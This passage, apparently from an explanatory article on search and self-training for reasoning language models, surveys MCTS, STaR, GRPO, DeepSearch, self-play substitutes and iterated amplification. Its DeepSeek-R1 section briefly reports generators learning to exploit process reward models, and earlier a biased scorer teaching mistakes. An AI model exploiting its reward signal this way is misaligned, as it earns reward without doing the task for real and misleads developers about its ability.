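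Their remedy is to sample the moves to try, without repeats. In the example, a sample of two then includes the third move about 49% of the time. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's prior probability and tries the moves with the highest totals. It then uses the same random numbers and the values it has found to make its final choice. If those values are exact, the chosen move is provably at least as good, on average, as a move drawn from the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a proof is unusual among variants of MCTS.

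The guarantee does not hold when the values are inexact. Oren and colleagues reduce the influence of uncertain estimates by multiplying each estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of its error and τ² is the expected spread of the true advantages. Their derivation assumes that the errors average to zero. A scorer that consistently overrates one kind of mistake violates this assumption, and a training loop that uses it would teach the generator to make that mistake.

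### Keeping the solutions that were right

With an answer key, a language model can learn from its own work without a search tree or a learned scorer. *STaR* (2022) has a model write out its reasoning for each problem, then trains it on the solutions that reach the right answer. For problems it got wrong, the model is shown the answer and writes a justification, which is also added to the training data. The method requires a model that already does better than chance, and it failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. It also has trouble with yes-or-no questions, because bad reasoning reaches the right answer half the time.

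Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left out the justifications because including them produced more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Their method samples many solutions, keeps those with right answers, trains the original model on them and repeats. They liken it to expert iteration, with plain sampling in place of MCTS. The expert is the generator plus the answer key, which removes solutions with wrong answers and leaves the rest in the same relative proportions. A model that imitated this expert perfectly would therefore solve every training problem for which the generator had found a solution.

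In practice, trained generators fall short of that ideal, but PaLM 2 models trained on solutions found by search did better at mathematics and programming than models trained on human-written solutions. They solved more problems both when given a single attempt and when given many. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds of training, possibly because the models were overfitting a small set of problems.

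Filtering also yields the fewest training examples for the problems the model is worst at. With 32 samples per problem, the model produces about 16 correct solutions to a problem it solves half the time, but has only a 28% chance of producing any to a problem it solves 1% of the time. A search that can find rarer solutions would be a stronger expert.

In *Alpha Math Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues trained a generator on the results of MCTS. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model about 15,000 questions with final answers but no worked solutions. In each of three rounds, the program built ten trees per question and sampled up to four correct and four incorrect solutions. The generator learned to write only the correct ones, whereas AlphaGo Zero's policy learned the whole distribution of visits. A value output on the same model learned the average result that the search had recorded at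 each step of both correct and incorrect solutions.

After training, accuracy on MATH rose from 33.2% to 53.6% without search at test time, and to 64.0% with MCTS. A beam search that kept three partial solutions and used the same value output reached 66.3%. Training on filtered samples also helps, so the rise from 33.2% doesn't by itself show that the training data had to come from tree search.

Wei and colleagues place two other systems in this family. ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses its search trees to estimate how much each step contributes to a right answer. It then uses the estimates to train a step scorer and to select solutions for training the generator. In rStar-Math (2025), each step includes Python code, and the search drops steps whose code fails to run. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that had scored 58.8% on MATH reached 90.0% with search at test time.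 A 236-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions for the first round, so the small model did not learn only from its own solutions.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a tree

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that they tried both process reward models and MCTS in large-scale training and abandoned them. They had three objections to process reward models. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels were too expensive to scale. Third, the generator learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model complicates training. They still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

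Their MCTS experiment closely followed AlphaZero. The model divided its answers into parts, a value model guided the search, and the solutions it found were used to train both models for the next round. But text has far more possible continuations than chess, and when the team capped the number at each node, the search got stuck in poor regions. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and the team could not train one accurate enough for results to keep improving from round to round. Search with a fixed value model could still help at test time. The account is brief, covers only one laboratory's attempts, and doesn't compare methods at equal compute, but its explanation is consistent with the measured errors of value networks on text.

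They trained the model on final answers instead, using GRPO, which credits each solution by how far its reward lies above or below its group's average. Writing Aᵢ for the credit of solution i, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives the quantity that training increases as

min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

averaged over the group. Here ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes any incentive to push this ratio beyond 1 + ε for a good solution or below 1 − ε for a bad one. The last term penalises the policy π for moving away from a reference model. The AlphaZero formula has a similar structure, with a gain in value set against a penalty for change.

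DeepSeek-R1-Zero received rewards only for right answers and the required format. During training, the share of problems it solved on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps without any examples of how to do so.

GRPO provides no training signal when every solution in a group gets the same reward. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all the solutions in a group of eight will be wrong 92% of the time. *CATPO* (2026) points out that tree-based versions have the same weakness when a tree's endings are all right or all wrong.

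### Bringing trees back into training

Sampling solutions takes up much of the computation in this kind of training, and a tree can reduce it because several solutions share a beginning. A tree can also give different credit to different steps. According to *GraphPO* (2026), TreeRL values a step by the share of right answers among the solutions that continue from it. If three out of four continuations of one step succeed, but only one out of four continuations of an alternative step does, the first step deserves more credit. Tree-GRPO, as *TRACE* (2026) describes it, compares solutions both within a branch of the tree and across all attempts at a problem.

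In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested MCTS on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of ordinary training. Their search doesn't use a learned value network. Instead, a program checks the answers at the ends of the tree and passes +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one back along the path, with more weight on later steps. If no answer is right, the search passes back the −1 from the wrong solution in which the model was most confident. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

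| Further training | Steps | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| DAPO, without trees | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| DAPO with a KL penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

With nearly equal compute, DeepSearch gained about 1.2 points over ordinary training. Adding a search tree was not enough to produce this gain, since the simplest version of DeepSearch lowered accuracy to 60.27%, below the starting model. The improvement came from a series of changes to how the method assigns credit and, finally, from choosing the next node to extend by comparing unfinished lines of reasoning across the whole tree. Search was also not the only difference from ordinary training, because DeepSearch trained on problems that the model rarely solved and saved the solutions it found.

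Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the learned visit counts, compared several training methods by applying them to the same starting models. The scores below are averages over five mathematics competitions.

| Model | Training | Direct sampling | MCTS at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO with an exploration bonus | 23.9% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard MCTS | 22.3% | 27.8% |
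| Qwen2.5-7B | MCTS with learned counts | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO with an exploration bonus | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard MCTS | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | MCTS with learned counts | 54.0% | 63.8% |

Under direct sampling, standard MCTS training beat DAPO by about one point, and a simple exploration bonus did as well or better without a tree. Trees can help training, but the gains in these experiments were much smaller than those in Go.

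### How much of the search the trained model absorbs

A network trained on the results of search does not copy the search perfectly, because searching again with the trained network still helps. In Go, search added over 2,000 Elo points to the fully trained AlphaGo Zero. In the second table above, MCTS at test time added 5.5 and 8.8 points to the two language models trained with standard MCTS, about as much as it added to those trained with DAPO (5.9 and 7.7). Part of these language-model gains may come from voting, because the test-time search rewarded answers that agreed with the majority.

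Networks can nevertheless learn a great deal from the results of search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish evaluate the moves in 10 million games and trained a 270-million-parameter network on about 15 billion of these evaluations. Training therefore depended on running Stockfish's search billions of times, but the trained network chose moves without any search and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. It remained weaker than Stockfish, and it couldn't recognise a draw by repetition because its input included only the current board.

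A language model can also learn to write out a search as text. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a model trained on chess, Hex and other games. In external search, a separate program ran MCTS and used the model to predict positions, moves and values. In internal search, the model wrote out a search tree before choosing its move. Both improved on the model's play without search, and external search reached grandmaster strength in chess while examining far fewer positions per move than ordinary engines do.

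A generator can learn from the full record of a search, including its mistakes. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24, using records of searches that included dead ends and returns to earlier states. The model solved considerably more problems than one trained only on ideal solutions. After further training on its own successes, it solved 36% of the problems it had previously failed to solve. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly proposes extending STaR's filter so that models learn reasoning strategies as well as finished arguments.

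Final-answer training can strengthen habits such as checking and backtracking if the model already has them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same training on Countdown. The Qwen model, which often checked its work and backtracked before this training, improved far more than the Llama model. Llama caught up after brief training on examples of these behaviours, even when the examples reached wrong answers.

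Backtracking in text takes tokens that could go to independent attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two with equal compute in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. Independent attempts did better on Countdown, and backtracking did better on Sudoku. So a model that has learned to search in its text may not search efficiently. But unlike with external search, no designer has to decide in advance what counts as a step or when to go back.

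### Whether training extends what the base model can reach

In the much-debated paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after final-answer training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts. The researchers concluded that training made the model better at finding solutions already within its reach and narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

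Both results can occur together. Suppose a base model solves half of its problems 30% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and training then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | Over 99% |
| Trained model | 45% | 61% |

One objection is that the comparison counts lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if the answer was correct and a language-model judge accepted the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. The result depends on the judge, but the tiny Pythia model's coverage on MATH suggests that the objection is serious.

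Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model had failed in every attempt. Later training of this model produced the starting point for DeepSearch. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which shares authors with *DeepSearch*, found, however, that training usually lost more solutions than it gained.

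Part of the disagreement is about what "reach" means. No number of failed attempts can prove that a solution was impossible for a model. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave every legal move some chance, so in that sense all of its later play was within reach from the start, but no one would have found that play by sampling random games. The practical issue is whether training can make a one-in-a-million solution common, which requires a training signal along the way. These experiments also used fairly small open models, so they don't settle the question for systems like those now producing new mathematics.

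### What replaces the opponent

Self-play provided that signal automatically. Even when AlphaGo Zero played at random, every game had a winner. As it improved, its opponent improved equally, so it kept winning about half its games and always had something to learn. A list of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability. If a model is so weak that it fails nearly all of them, or so strong that it solves nearly all of them, most groups of solutions give GRPO no signal.

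Developers can select problems by difficulty to imitate a matched opponent. DAPO discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. DeepSearch keeps only problems with a low success rate. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) varies the search instead. It multiplies the maximum number of branching points, and the maximum number of new attempts at each, by 1 − V, where V is the fraction of first attempts at the problem that succeed. If both maximums are four, a problem with V = 0.75 gets one branching point with one new attempt, and a problem with V = 0.25 gets three branching points with three new attempts at each. In single-player tasks, a program's past scores can also serve as the opponent, and a result that beats them counts as a win.

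All these methods eventually run out of suitable problems unless someone supplies more. AlphaProof avoided this by training on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming puzzles and solve them, while a Python interpreter checked both the puzzles and the answers. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 minus the average success rate in solving it, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125.

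The interpreter determines the right answer, as the rules do in Go, but problems in ordinary language have no equivalent check. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues rewarded one copy of a model for setting problems that a second copy solved about half the time, and treated the second copy's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder, these answers were right less often, so training rewarded mistakes more often.

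Even with an exact verifier, a problem's difficulty is only a rough guide to whether it is worth learning. A long multiplication can be as hard for a model as an interesting theorem. In Go, the opponent's attempts to win kept the difficulty relevant to playing well, although the attacks on KataGo showed that they never did so completely.

### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the loop as a model for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he compared MCTS to a person who answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones and giving these to copies of an AI assistant. The person and the copies together are slower than one assistant but more capable. A new assistant learns to imitate their answers, as AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate the search, and copies of the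 new assistant then help with harder questions. The hope is that if the first assistant does what the person wants, and each round preserves this, the later ones will too. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) showed in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* that a model could learn several algorithmic tasks this way without seeing the right answers to the hard cases. Those tasks divide neatly into smaller ones, but many questions about what people want may not. The proposal also lacks the exact game scores that corrected errors in AlphaGo Zero's training, so a misjudgment in one round could pass into the next.
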